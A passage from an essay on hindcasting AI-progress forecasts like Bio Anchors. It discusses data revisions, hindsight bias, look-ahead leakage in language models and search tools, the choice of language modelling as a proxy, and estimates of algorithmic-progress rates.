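McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003) dispute this in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*. They worked at the Conference Board, the business research group that publishes the index. They forecast growth in a broader measure of the economy and found that even the versions of the index published at the time improved the forecasts. They attribute most changes in the index's components to better data becoming available or old data being discontinued, although they concede that the 1996 list of components removed two false alarms from the index's history and that they can't rule out selection bias. How useful the index was in real time therefore seems to depend on the forecasting model and the target. But Diebold and Rudebusch's comparison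 shows that a test can produce opposite results on revised and unrevised data, and a hindcaster who has both versions can run the same comparison.

### The public record of AI progress

AI has no statistical agency or official archive of old figures, and much of the apparent record of the early 2010s was reconstructed later. For example, the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, reported that training took five to six days on two graphics cards. Today's charts show the number of arithmetic operations used to train AlexNet, which researchers estimated years later from details like these.

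A forecaster in 2013 could have done the same multiplication to estimate training computation. But seeing a trend takes dozens of such estimates, and a forecaster who had never seen them charted would have had less reason to think computation was the right thing to plot. A hindcaster should therefore say whether only the inputs to the estimates were public by the vantage date, or whether someone had already compiled the estimates by then. The second standard is stricter, and data that meet it are closer to what a forecaster would have used.

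The choice of systems on the chart can also let in later information, because a database of "notable" systems depends partly on later judgements about which ones mattered. Epoch AI's database, for example, accepts a system if its paper has enough citations, which take years to gather. Fitting a 2014 trend to such a list repeats the error of the index-membership study, in which investors in 2001 appeared to buy the winners of 2006.

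In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the record on 62 AI systems as it stood on 12 August 2026. Costa chose the systems for their importance or for the data available about them, so the audit's percentages don't describe AI systems in general. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions.

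Of the 62 systems, 43 had an estimate of training computation. All 35 systems whose developers had released the trained model had an estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems did not, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. If researchers estimate those figures in 2029, a hindcast that starts from 2026 and uses them will include information that no forecaster could have had in 2026.

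Costa's most useful result for hindcasting concerns a change of instrument. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures them by their time horizon. This is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a system succeeds half the time. METR has published two versions of the measure, 1.0 and 1.1. Costa took the seven systems measured on both and fitted a line on a logarithmic scale:

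$$\log_2(\text{horizon in 1.1}) = \alpha + 1.206 \times \log_2(\text{horizon in 1.0})$$

If the slope were 1, version 1.1 would multiply every horizon by the same factor. The trend line would move up or down, but horizons would double at the same rate. With a slope of 1.206, each doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If horizons doubled every seven months on version 1.0, they would double every 7 ÷ 1.206 = 5.8 months on version 1.1. Over three years, horizons for the same AI systems would grow roughly 35-fold on the old version and roughly 74-fold on the new one.

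Seven systems are too few to estimate the size of this effect precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the seven months could become anything from 5.0 to 6.9. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. The method also treats the old scores as exact, and errors in them would normally make the slope look too shallow. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10 per cent departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. The change in slope is probably real, but 1.206 is too uncertain to use as a precise conversion factor.

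A forecaster in 2025 had only version 1.0, so a hindcast from that year should fit its trend to version 1.0 and, if possible, score the outcome on version 1.0 too. If later systems have scores only on version 1.1, the hindcaster has to convert them and include the uncertainty of the conversion in the result. The worst choice is to join early scores from one version to late scores from the other, because some of the apparent progress may then come from the change of test.

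Conversions between benchmark scores can depend on the scale used. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.976 in log-odds (the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones), which suggests that they differ by a roughly constant amount. The slope was 1.312 for raw percentages and 1.984 for logarithms of the scores. A hindcaster who knows the outcome could pick the scale that best fits it, and any of these choices would look like a technical detail.

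The record also contains less evidence than the number of data points suggests. METR's time-horizon measurements supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so an error in METR's method would affect most of the results at once. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, so a hindcast that predicts time horizons from compute would have very little data to fit.

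Costa stores releases, results, corrections and changes of method as separate dated events, each with its source. Economists have similar records. Someone in 2030 could use Costa's to reconstruct what the public knew in August 2026. A hindcaster working from a vantage date of 2014 has to go back to papers, talks and surveys from the time.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Point-in-time data don't help much if the person choosing the assumptions can't set aside what happened next. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested whether people can do this. In the first experiment, participants read short accounts of unfamiliar events. One account described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible results: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate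 without one.

Fischhoff told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of the other four groups that a different one of the four results had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each result had been, given the facts in the account. The group that wasn't told the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while the group told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 per cent. All the groups read the same account, so its facts could not have justified both increases.

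Participants also gave more weight to the facts that fitted the ending they had heard. This may be the more serious problem for a hindcaster. Someone reading the AI papers of 2012 today will notice the remarks about larger networks and faster graphics cards, and sincerely regard them as the important evidence of the time.

In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the ending to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it, or to answer as other students who didn't know it would. They still gave the reported ending too high a probability. A hindcaster who asks "What would I have assumed in 2014?" is attempting the same task, but has to set aside far more knowledge than one sentence about a little-known war.

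Warnings don't seem to reduce hindsight bias much. In experiments published in 1977, Fischhoff described the bias to participants and urged them to resist it, with little effect. Arguing for other outcomes works better. In a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who did not. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), who used the Gurkha war again, found that asking people for ten ways events might have gone differently made the bias worse. Apparently, people who struggled to think of ten took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable.

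Before choosing any settings, a hindcaster should write down the best case for two or three directions that AI might have taken instead, using arguments that people made at the time. This probably reduces the bias, but these experiments give no evidence that it removes the bias completely.

### Language models asked to reason "as of 2016"

A language model released in 2026 has learned from text written long after 2016, including many accounts of which methods succeeded, so a hindcaster who asks it to reason as of 2016 and choose the growth rates may still let in later information. Finance researchers have measured what happens when people use such models to "forecast" the past.

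Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, checked a language model's predictions for information that nobody could have had at the time. They took 1,000 earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with investors, from September to November 2019. They gave the opening of each call to Llama 2, whose training text ran into the 2020s, and asked it to predict the company's risks for 2020. They told it to consider only information up to the date of the call. Even so, 6.8 per cent of the answers contained the term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place. Without that instruction, the share was 12.2 per cent.

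The instruction removed almost half of the obvious anachronisms, but other traces of later knowledge remained. Sarkar and Vafa ran the same exercise on calls from 2018, asking for risks in 2019. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2 per cent of those answers, against 8.0 per cent of the answers about 2020. When they added "supply chain" to the search terms, the figures rose to 19.7 and 26.6 per cent. A reader who saw only one answer mentioning supply chains would have no reason to suspect it. Similarly, a model asked to reason as of 2016 might never mention GPT-3 but still choose faster growth in spending than forecasters would have that year.

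Their second test used elections to the US House of Representatives. They gave the model biographies of the two leading candidates and asked it which was more likely to win. In races decided by 0.5 to 2 per cent, which researchers usually treat as unpredictable, the model picked the winner 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

Hiding names and dates does not reliably work either. After Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from earnings-call extracts, GPT-4 still identified the company in 70 per cent of them, and in 61 per cent when they removed the company's products as well. For extracts without dates, its guesses of the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual year. AI history would be at least as hard to disguise, since a description of a contest with a million labelled images points to the early 2010s.

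These tests can prove that later information leaked, but a clean result can't prove that none did. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a way to estimate how much a model's apparent skill depends on recall. They give the model a company's name and a date, with no news at all, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure, Lookahead Propensity (LAP), is the probability the model assigns to the first two answers:

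$$\text{LAP} = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$$

On 28 July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose as much as 318 per cent the next day. Given only the company and the date, Llama 3.3 assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Across the sample, LAP was well above zero for the years covered by the training text and fell almost to zero straight after the text ended in December 2023.

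Gao and colleagues then check whether the model's ordinary forecasts, which do use the news, work better where recall is stronger. They fit a regression of the form

$$\text{outcome} = a + b \cdot \text{forecast} + c \cdot \text{LAP} + d \cdot (\text{forecast} \times \text{LAP})$$

A positive d indicates look-ahead bias, because it means the forecasts are most useful on the dates the model can recall. In the test with news headlines, a one-step increase in the model's forecast was associated with a 0.21 per cent higher next-day return. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP added 0.067 percentage points to that effect, or about a third. For forecasts of company investment, the same increase in LAP strengthened the effect by about 12 per cent. In both tests, the added effect was no longer statistically significant for dates after the training text ended.

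The regression needs many outcomes, so it has the same limitation for AI milestones as White's Reality Check. The recall question is still useful by itself. For example, a hindcaster can ask a model, with no other information, when a computer first beat a leading professional at Go. If the model gives the right year with high confidence, it can't serve as an uninformed forecaster from before that year. This test would almost certainly rule out any current leading model.

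### Leaks through search

A model that doesn't know the outcome can still find it by searching. Most search services let users exclude pages published after a given date, but these filters fail surprisingly often. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that searches for news before estimating a probability. In one test, they asked a search service about the fashion company Tapestry as of 21 July 2024. The answer included the share price from July 2025, taken from a live display on an older page. Wikipedia articles cause a similar problem because search services return the current version whatever date the user sets.

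Alur and colleagues used another language model to look for leaks of later information in 4,411 search responses, and checked 502 of them by hand to find out how often the model was wrong. They estimated that about 1.65 per cent of responses contained leaks. They measured forecast accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Removing every flagged response changed the system's score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Setting the forecast to 50 per cent on every question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166.

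The leak detector missed nine of the 25 real leaks in the sample checked by hand, so filtering did not remove every leak. But leaks probably made little difference to this system's results, since it also did well on questions whose outcomes were not yet known. On 64 such questions from a prediction market, it scored 0.100 against 0.111 for the market's prices, although the sample was too small to show a statistically significant difference.

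Leakage was much higher when the same system used one of OpenAI's openly released models on another set of questions, with 17 per cent of searches returning information about the outcome and 57 per cent of questions affected. Alur and colleagues dismissed that model's score of 0.1076, apparently the best of all those tested, as an illusion. The amount of leakage depends on what the model searches for as well as on the search service, so a low rate for one combination of model and service doesn't mean the rate will be low for another.

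A frozen archive is safer than a date filter. For *HINDCAST* (2026), Ye, Dineen and colleagues built one from about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, captured month by month from January 2024 to January 2026. For each question, the system can retrieve only items created before a chosen moment, and later edits don't alter the stored copies. The researchers tested nine openly available models on 216 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all of which closed after the models' training ended.

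Access to the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. The largest relative improvement was 23 per cent, from 0.234 to 0.179. The archive helped most with sport and awards, but made answers worse for entertainment, where most questions asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, and models without the archive usually answered no. With the archive, they found enthusiastic posts from fans and treated them as evidence. A hindcast that draws on AI commentary from 2014 would have the same difficulty separating excitement from information.

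The archive excludes later text, but the questions were chosen with hindsight. Ye and colleagues wanted questions that people had discussed on Reddit before the event. An automated check was given each result and searched the archive for evidence supporting it, and they kept only questions with strong evidence. This favours cases where the early discussion pointed towards the right answer, so it probably exaggerates how much the archive helps. Someone hindcasting AI progress would make the same mistake by selecting milestones that had clear early signs. The forecasts were also short-range, with a median of 23 days between the archive's last usable post and the market's close, whereas a hindcast of AI progress may look ahead ten years.

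For AI research, preprint servers that keep every dated version of a paper are close to a frozen archive. Leaderboards and encyclopedia articles are comparable only if someone saved a copy at the time.

### When later training makes forecasts worse

Later information doesn't always improve a hindcast. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast share returns from past returns and use no text. Another team had trained a separate copy of each model for every year, using only data up to the end of that year. This let Chen and colleagues give the same price history to a copy whose training data stopped before the forecast date and to copies trained on one to three more years of data.

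For models trained on American returns, the copies with later data did worse in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecasting distance. The median loss of accuracy was 5.94 per cent of the error of a simple benchmark, which predicts that returns will equal their past average. Ordinary updating doesn't explain this, because an extra year of data from before the forecast date reduced the error by 0.72 percentage points on the same scale, while the first year that ran past the forecast date increased it by 5.65 points. The results were more mixed with other training data. For models trained on returns around the world, later data improved accuracy on the American market by a median of 1.37 points.

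Chen and colleagues suggest that patterns from later markets can be less useful for earlier ones, but they stress that a hindcast made with later data is invalid even if the data made it less accurate. Their result is not very reassuring for someone using a language model to reconstruct an AI forecast. A model of share returns learns general patterns, whereas a language model may have been trained on text reporting that a particular program won at Go in a particular year. Even for language models in finance, Chen and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding that later text improves measured performance and others finding no consistent benefit. A hindcaster therefore has to measure the effect each time, by running the same task with a model exposed to later text and a point-in-time model.

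### Models trained only on text from before the vantage date

The most direct solution is to train a language model only on text written before the vantage date, and several such models now exist. Ye and colleagues cite Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (numbers set during training) whose training text stops at 1930. Gao and colleagues mention a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (fragments of text) filtered by date. Neither is large by current standards. One recent family has models for different years, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, which is what a hindcast from 2014 or 2016 would need.

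Such a model could choose assumptions without knowing the outcome. A hindcaster could give it the computing prices and research results of 2014 and ask how fast spending on the largest AI projects might grow. Asking a thousand times would give a range of answers that no one had chosen to fit the known outcome. That range could replace the hand-picked one in the random-settings comparison described earlier.

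The cutoff has to apply to all stages of training. Developers usually train a model on a large body of text first and then on examples of good answers, which may be much newer. The Llama 2 model in Sarkar and Vafa's first experiment had main training text that ended in September 2022, but its later tuning used data up to July 2023. Examples written in 2025 could teach a model with a 2014 cutoff to talk about AI as people did in 2025. Wrongly dated web pages can also leak later information. Before trusting the model, a hindcaster should look for anachronisms in its answers and ask it about outcomes it shouldn't know.

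Text written before the cutoff can still carry hindsight if someone selected it later. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a model trained on old news about companies that survived. The collection would leave out many companies that failed, even if every article predated the cutoff. A collection of AI papers from before 2014 would have the same fault if its compilers favoured papers that later became famous, because neural networks would make up a larger share of it than they did of the field at the time.

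A small model may also make poor choices for reasons unrelated to hindsight. It will tend to reproduce what people commonly wrote, which may differ from what a careful forecaster would have concluded. If its settings give a bad hindcast, the cause may be the small model's choices rather than the forecasting model under test. The equations can also reflect hindsight, because Cotra designed Bio Anchors in 2020. Even if a 2014 model chose every input, the decision to forecast AI from computation would still come from someone who had seen the following six years.

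Finally, the person writing the question can reveal later information through its wording. Asking a 2014 model "How much computation will language modelling need?" reveals that language modelling and computation both matter, which is a large part of what a forecaster in 2014 didn't know. A more neutral first question would ask which measures of AI progress an expert should follow and why, so that the model proposes the candidates. Even then, the hindcaster can reword the question until the answers look sensible, and in 2026 an answer may look sensible just because it is close to what happened. To limit this, the hindcaster can fix the wording before seeing any answers, have several people write their own versions, and publish every version with its results.

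## Choosing language modelling as the measure of progress

Someone running a hindcast in 2026 will probably think first of testing the model on language, because that is where AI progress became general. This makes the proxy for progress the choice most exposed to hindsight. A hindcaster can check a 2014 price for computation against a 2014 catalogue, but there is no comparable record of the right proxy, and researchers at the time disagreed about it. The choice of proxy also comes before the others, because it determines the target the model must reach, the papers that supply the rate of algorithmic progress and the systems whose history the hindcaster looks up.

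### What forecasters could have defended in 2010 and 2016

At least six fields had a reasonable claim:

| Field | Evidence in 2010 | Evidence in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Computers had beaten the world chess champion, but still lost to Go professionals on a full-sized board | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players |
| Image recognition | The yearly ImageNet contest had just begun | Networks had matched a person's error rate on ImageNet |
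| Speech | Researchers had years of error rates on recorded telephone calls | Microsoft reported matching professional transcribers |
| Robotics | Driverless cars had finished a mock city course in 2007 | Several companies were testing driverless cars on public roads |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in simulated worlds | Few results | One learning method had mastered dozens of Atari games |
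| Language | The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation | Google was moving its translation service to neural networks |

At a 2009 conference on AGI, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 attendees about milestones that some specialists then considered signs of progress. They asked when a machine would pass the Turing test, do third-grade schoolwork, do science worthy of a Nobel Prize and surpass people altogether. All four involve language to some extent, but none was a score that anyone could plot against computation.

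In June 2016 OpenAI, then six months old, published technical goals that included a household robot, an agent with useful understanding of language, and a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games. That December it released Universe, a collection of games, websites and other software, as a platform for "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence". OpenAI, which later built GPT-3, therefore treated language as one route among several and built its broadest test of general ability around simulated tasks. The same year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry and playing the video game StarCraft to translating speech and writing a bestseller.

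Even in early 2020, a forecaster who believed that computation drives progress had good reason to watch games rather than language modelling. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) quotes Cotra's remark that AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, had the most computation-heavy training run of 2019, at about 10^23 operations.

Choosing only language for a hindcast from 2010 or 2016 is a form of survivorship bias among research programmes. A forecasting model that ties ability to computation may predict progress well in language and badly in household robots, and a hindcast that covers only language can't show this.

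### How the proxy changes the rate of algorithmic progress

Cotra relied mainly on the 16-month halving time for image recognition reported in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown trained each network until it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and the best one from 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet.

Cotra then assumed slower progress than this, about 30 per cent a year according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Her reasons were sensible. Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear score, so large groups could work on it directly, whereas nobody could measure the computation needed for a transformative system. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. But Epoch AI's later estimate, which Crox used in his rerun, is about threefold a year, close to several estimates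 for language models. Over ten years, the ImageNet rate and the threefold rate give very different gains:

$$2^{120/16} \approx 180 \qquad\qquad 3^{10} \approx 59{,}000$$

The gap is 2.5 orders of magnitude. Cotra's 30 per cent a year gives a factor of about 14, which is another 1.1 orders of magnitude lower. Her decision to assume a slower pace therefore explains less than a third of the total shortfall.

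In the earlier worked example, the spending and hardware trends together add 0.29 orders of magnitude a year. Adding the ImageNet rate of 0.23 brings the total to 0.52, while adding the threefold language-modelling rate of 0.48 brings it to 0.77. A gap of six orders of magnitude closes in 11.6 years at the first total and 7.8 years at the second. A hindcaster can therefore make the forecast date nearly four years earlier by switching from images to language, without changing the anchor or the spending trend.

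Some of this freedom existed in 2020. Hernandez and Brown also reported faster gains in Go, the video game Dota 2 and machine translation, and said it was unclear how far any of these trends would carry over to other tasks. Someone running a hindcast from 2020 could therefore defend a faster rate by citing the same paper that Cotra used.

A forecaster in 2016 would have had only older work, such as *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 study by Katja Grace of problems including chess, Go and physics simulations. Grace found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, but warned that the estimates were probably optimistic, partly because fast-moving problems attract attention. Paul Christiano, a researcher whom Cotra consulted, thought Grace's results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. With the same spending and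 hardware trends, a gap of six orders of magnitude would close between mid-2026 and mid-2031 at those rates, compared with late 2023 at the threefold rate.

### There is no single rate for language

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes Cotra's error to measuring progress on an easy task. Because AlexNet-level image recognition was easy, researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, while many remained for frontier AI. The essay adds that the apparent speed of progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

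This is probably part of the explanation, but method matters too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, draws on a later ImageNet estimate with a halving time of nine months (uncertainty range 4 to 25 months) and a language estimate of 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3 months). These ranges overlap too much to distinguish the two fields. Hernandez and Brown's result was also sensitive to small decisions. If AlexNet's creators had stopped training after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, with almost no loss of accuracy, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A smoother training schedule, which Hernandez and Brown gave to every network except AlexNet, often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

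The language estimates have their own problems. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find the innovations responsible. The researchers removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much extra computation it needed to reach the same result. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the main earlier type of language network, at several sizes.

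At small scale, all the innovations Gundlach and colleagues could identify gave a combined gain of less than 100-fold. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a gain of about 350-fold, and that the total gain was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters.

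A hindcast from 2012 that uses the rate measured from 2012 to 2023 lets in later information about both the transformer, which appeared in 2017, and the huge budgets that made it effective. The dating formula also treats algorithms and spending as separate trends, but the evidence above suggests that slower growth in spending would have slowed the gain from algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point, that algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large training runs.

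The choice of baseline can completely change the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers of a recent design. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

| Estimate | Rate | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 1.3-fold a year | 14 |
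| ImageNet, Hernandez and Brown | Halving every 16 months | 180 |
| Language, Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold a year | 1,700 |
| ImageNet, later estimate | Halving every 9 months | 10,000 |
| Language, estimate used by Tadepalli | Halving every 8.4 months | 20,000 |
| Epoch AI's figure in Crox's rerun | Threefold a year | 59,000 |

On a logarithmic scale, the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is closer to the 2020 ImageNet figure than to the threefold one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a higher figure of about sixfold a year for modern models, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a published range of threefold to 60-fold.

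Some of these figures measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates the fall in computation needed for a fixed level of ability from the rise in ability for a fixed amount of computation. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites both the 16-month halving and a 280-fold fall, over two years, in the cost of running a model with a given test score, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The figures also depend on which models are used as the starting point. If the first model to reach a score used a great deal of computation, the next models to reach it look extremely efficient by comparison.

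Tadepalli pools four estimates, giving most weight to the efficiency of running models, and gets a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Over ten years, the ends of that range give gains of about 70-fold and 600 million-fold. "The language rate" is therefore too vague to serve as an input. A hindcaster who uses a language rate has to state the period, the size of the training runs and the starting model, and each choice leaves room to pick a convenient figure.

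### Would machine vision have surprised Bio Anchors?

Yudkowsky's question about how well Bio Anchors fits the past came up again in the comments on Sam Clarke's 2022 post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. Jacob Cannell, who had just published a rival model, argued that the main anchors fail badly when applied to networks that match primate vision or the brain's language areas. He called the anchors "wildly miscalibrated" and said they overestimate the computation those networks needed by orders of magnitude. He added that there was barely any attempt to make the model reproduce the historical record.

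His interlocutor called this unfair, saying that Bio Anchors was the best public model by many measures and "does postdict the past reasonably well", but conceded that Cannell's model fitted the past better and that Cotra's compute requirements were orders of magnitude too high. The interlocutor also thought it plausible that progress in vision would have been very different from what Bio Anchors predicted. These concessions greatly weakened the defence. Cannell admitted that he hadn't looked at Bio Anchors while writing his own model and would need to study it more closely to compare the two, and neither of them produced a calculation.

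Cannell overstated one point, because Cotra had checked at least one anchor against the past. She doubted the anchor based on the computation in a single human lifetime, partly because it implied a substantial chance that developers could already have trained a transformative model with less computation than AlphaStar used. Cannell's own model, which holds that ability tracks total training computation, has a problem with survivorship bias. He supported it with a list of animal brains and successful networks that he drew up in 2022, and the list omits networks that used a great deal of computation and achieved little.

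To settle the dispute, someone would have to run the Bio Anchors recipe for part of a brain and compare the result with a network that does the same job. In simplified form, the recipe multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times D$$

F is the number of operations the network performs per second. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of activity it takes to learn whether an attempt went well. D is the number of training examples. If a brain, in round figures, performs 10^15 operations a second and has 10^14 synapses (the connections between neurons), a network ten times that size performs 10^16 operations a second and has 10^15 parameters. With one example per parameter, D is also 10^15. For a region that makes up a fraction r of the brain, F and D are both multiplied by r, so the requirement, F × H × D, is r² × 10^31 × H.

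For the outcome, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* offers a candidate. It compares CoAtNet-7, an image-recognition network that took about 2 × 10^23 operations to train, with V1, the first stage of the visual cortex, which has about 0.3 per cent of the brain's neurons. The rough results are:

| Brain region | Horizon | Network size relative to the region | Computation required | Compared with CoAtNet-7 |
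|---|---|---|---|---|
| All visual areas, about 10% of the brain | 1 second | Ten times | 10^29 | 500,000 times as much |
| V1 | 1 second | Ten times | 9 × 10^25 | 450 times as much |
| V1 | 0.1 seconds | Ten times | 9 × 10^24 | 45 times as much |
| V1 | 0.1 seconds | Equal | 9 × 10^22 | About half as much |

If effective compute grows by 0.52 orders of magnitude a year, the first row makes the forecast about 11 years late and the second about five. The last row makes it slightly early, but that row is hard to defend because V1 mostly detects simple features such as edges and can't recognise objects by itself. These figures favour Cannell. But CoAtNet-7 only labels pictures, while the visual cortex also handles depth and movement, so the comparison may overstate what the network can do.

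A proper test would fix the region, the horizon and the standard for "matching" vision before anyone worked out the answer, and would use only brain estimates made before the vantage date. The choice of standard alone could change the result substantially. Networks passed human accuracy on ImageNet around 2015, but they still made simple mistakes that people don't, and Cannell himself ranked a 2021 network somewhere between a monkey's visual cortex and a person's. If the 2015 networks count, they matched human vision earlier and with less computation, and Bio Anchors looks worse.

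### When language is a fair choice

The best defence of choosing language modelling begins with people who singled it out before it succeeded. In 2006 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter launched a prize for compressing 100 million bytes of Wikipedia text. He reasoned that a program can compress text well only if it predicts the text well, and that good prediction takes something like understanding. Developers now train language models in a very similar way, by having them predict text, so a hindcaster starting from 2010 can choose language modelling based on a document available at the time.

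The prize's results would have looked unpromising, though, because between 2006 and 2009 the winners reduced the compressed size of the text only from about 18 million bytes to about 16 million. The rules limited running time and memory, so nobody could have used the results to show that more computation brings better predictions. A forecaster in 2010 who chose language for Hutter's reasons would still have lacked the trend that makes a language hindcast work today.

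Another defence is that Bio Anchors concerns general AI, so it should be tested on the field that proved general. On this view, a poor result on Go or robotics matters little, because the model was not designed to predict progress in either. The argument holds for a conditional hindcast, in which the hindcaster specifies the winning field in advance and tests the model's timing. That test is useful to someone who forecasts from 2026 and expects language models to remain the main route to general AI. It gives no evidence that anyone could have made the forecast in 2010, when the winning field was unknown.

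Language can also pass the strict test if it follows from a rule that people could have applied at the vantage date. One such rule is to choose the field in which one system handles the widest range of tasks. In late 2020, with GPT-3 available, this rule would have led to language. In 2016 it would more likely have led to Atari game playing, even though those systems had to be trained separately for each game. Language alone is therefore a defensible proxy from about 2020, but for earlier dates it should be listed alongside other fields.

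### Running every proxy

For earlier vantage dates, the hindcaster should take candidate measures of progress from documents of the time, run the hindcast on each and report the spread of results. Hindsight can also influence the choice of documents, so the hindcaster has to set the rule for choosing them first. The rule might be to use every survey of AI researchers and every large laboratory's published goals from the previous three years, and to include each field that at least two of these documents mention. For 2016, the candidates would include robots, games and language, which both OpenAI's goals and the survey by Grace and colleagues mention.

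Each field then needs a target from the same documents. Hernandez and Brown note that machines took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet and nine months on GLUE, a collection of language tests. The choice of test within a field can therefore matter as much as the choice of field. A hindcast from 2016 cannot use later measures such as METR's time horizons. Each field also needs its own rate of algorithmic progress, taken from studies of the period. Where no study exists, the hindcaster can use a general range such as the one in Grace's 2013 work, taken directly from that work because Christiano's summary of it dates from 2020.

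The results include fields whose targets remain unmet. If the model forecast a household robot for 2022 and no robot had met the target by 2026, the error is at least four years and still growing. Excluding this forecast would reintroduce the survivorship bias.

Suppose the language run misses by one year and the runs for five other fields miss by four to nine years. Someone who publishes only the language run reports a one-year error, but a forecaster in 2016 who had to pick a field without knowing which would lead AI progress would probably have missed by much more. In that case, the model's success depended on choosing the field in hindsight. If all six runs instead land within a year or two of the truth, the choice of field hardly matters and the language result deserves more trust.

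## Choosing anchors, spending and growth rates that are known to fit

With the proxy settled, the hindcaster still has to choose an anchor and growth rates. An invented example shows how much room these choices leave. Suppose a hindcast starts in 2016, when the largest relevant training run used 10^20 operations. The hindcaster considers three possible requirements for a milestone and three growth rates for effective compute, in orders of magnitude a year. The dating formula gives nine forecasts:

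| Requirement in operations | Growth of 0.25 | Growth of 0.5 | Growth of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2028 | 2022 | 2019 |
| 10^25 | 2036 | 2026 | 2021 |
| 10^27 | 2044 | 2030 | 2023 |

If the milestone arrived in 2021, four of the nine dates fall within two years of it. Each requirement has at least one growth rate that fits, even though the highest requirement is 10,000 times the lowest. A good fit doesn't show that the anchor was right, because an error in the requirement can cancel an error in the growth rate.

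The errors stop cancelling when someone uses the model for a different target. In the hindcast, the variant with a requirement of 10^23 and growth of 0.5 misses by one year, and the variant with 10^27 and growth of 1 misses by two. For a system that needs 10^33 operations, the first growth rate gives a forecast of 2042 and the second gives 2029. These forecasts are 13 years apart, even though the hindcast offered almost no reason to prefer either variant.

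Hindcasters can avoid this problem by supporting each input with evidence other than the fit. Growth in computation is recorded separately, so they can check whether 1 order of magnitude a year was a reasonable estimate in 2016. The anchor usually has no such record, so it is tempting to choose whichever one fits best.

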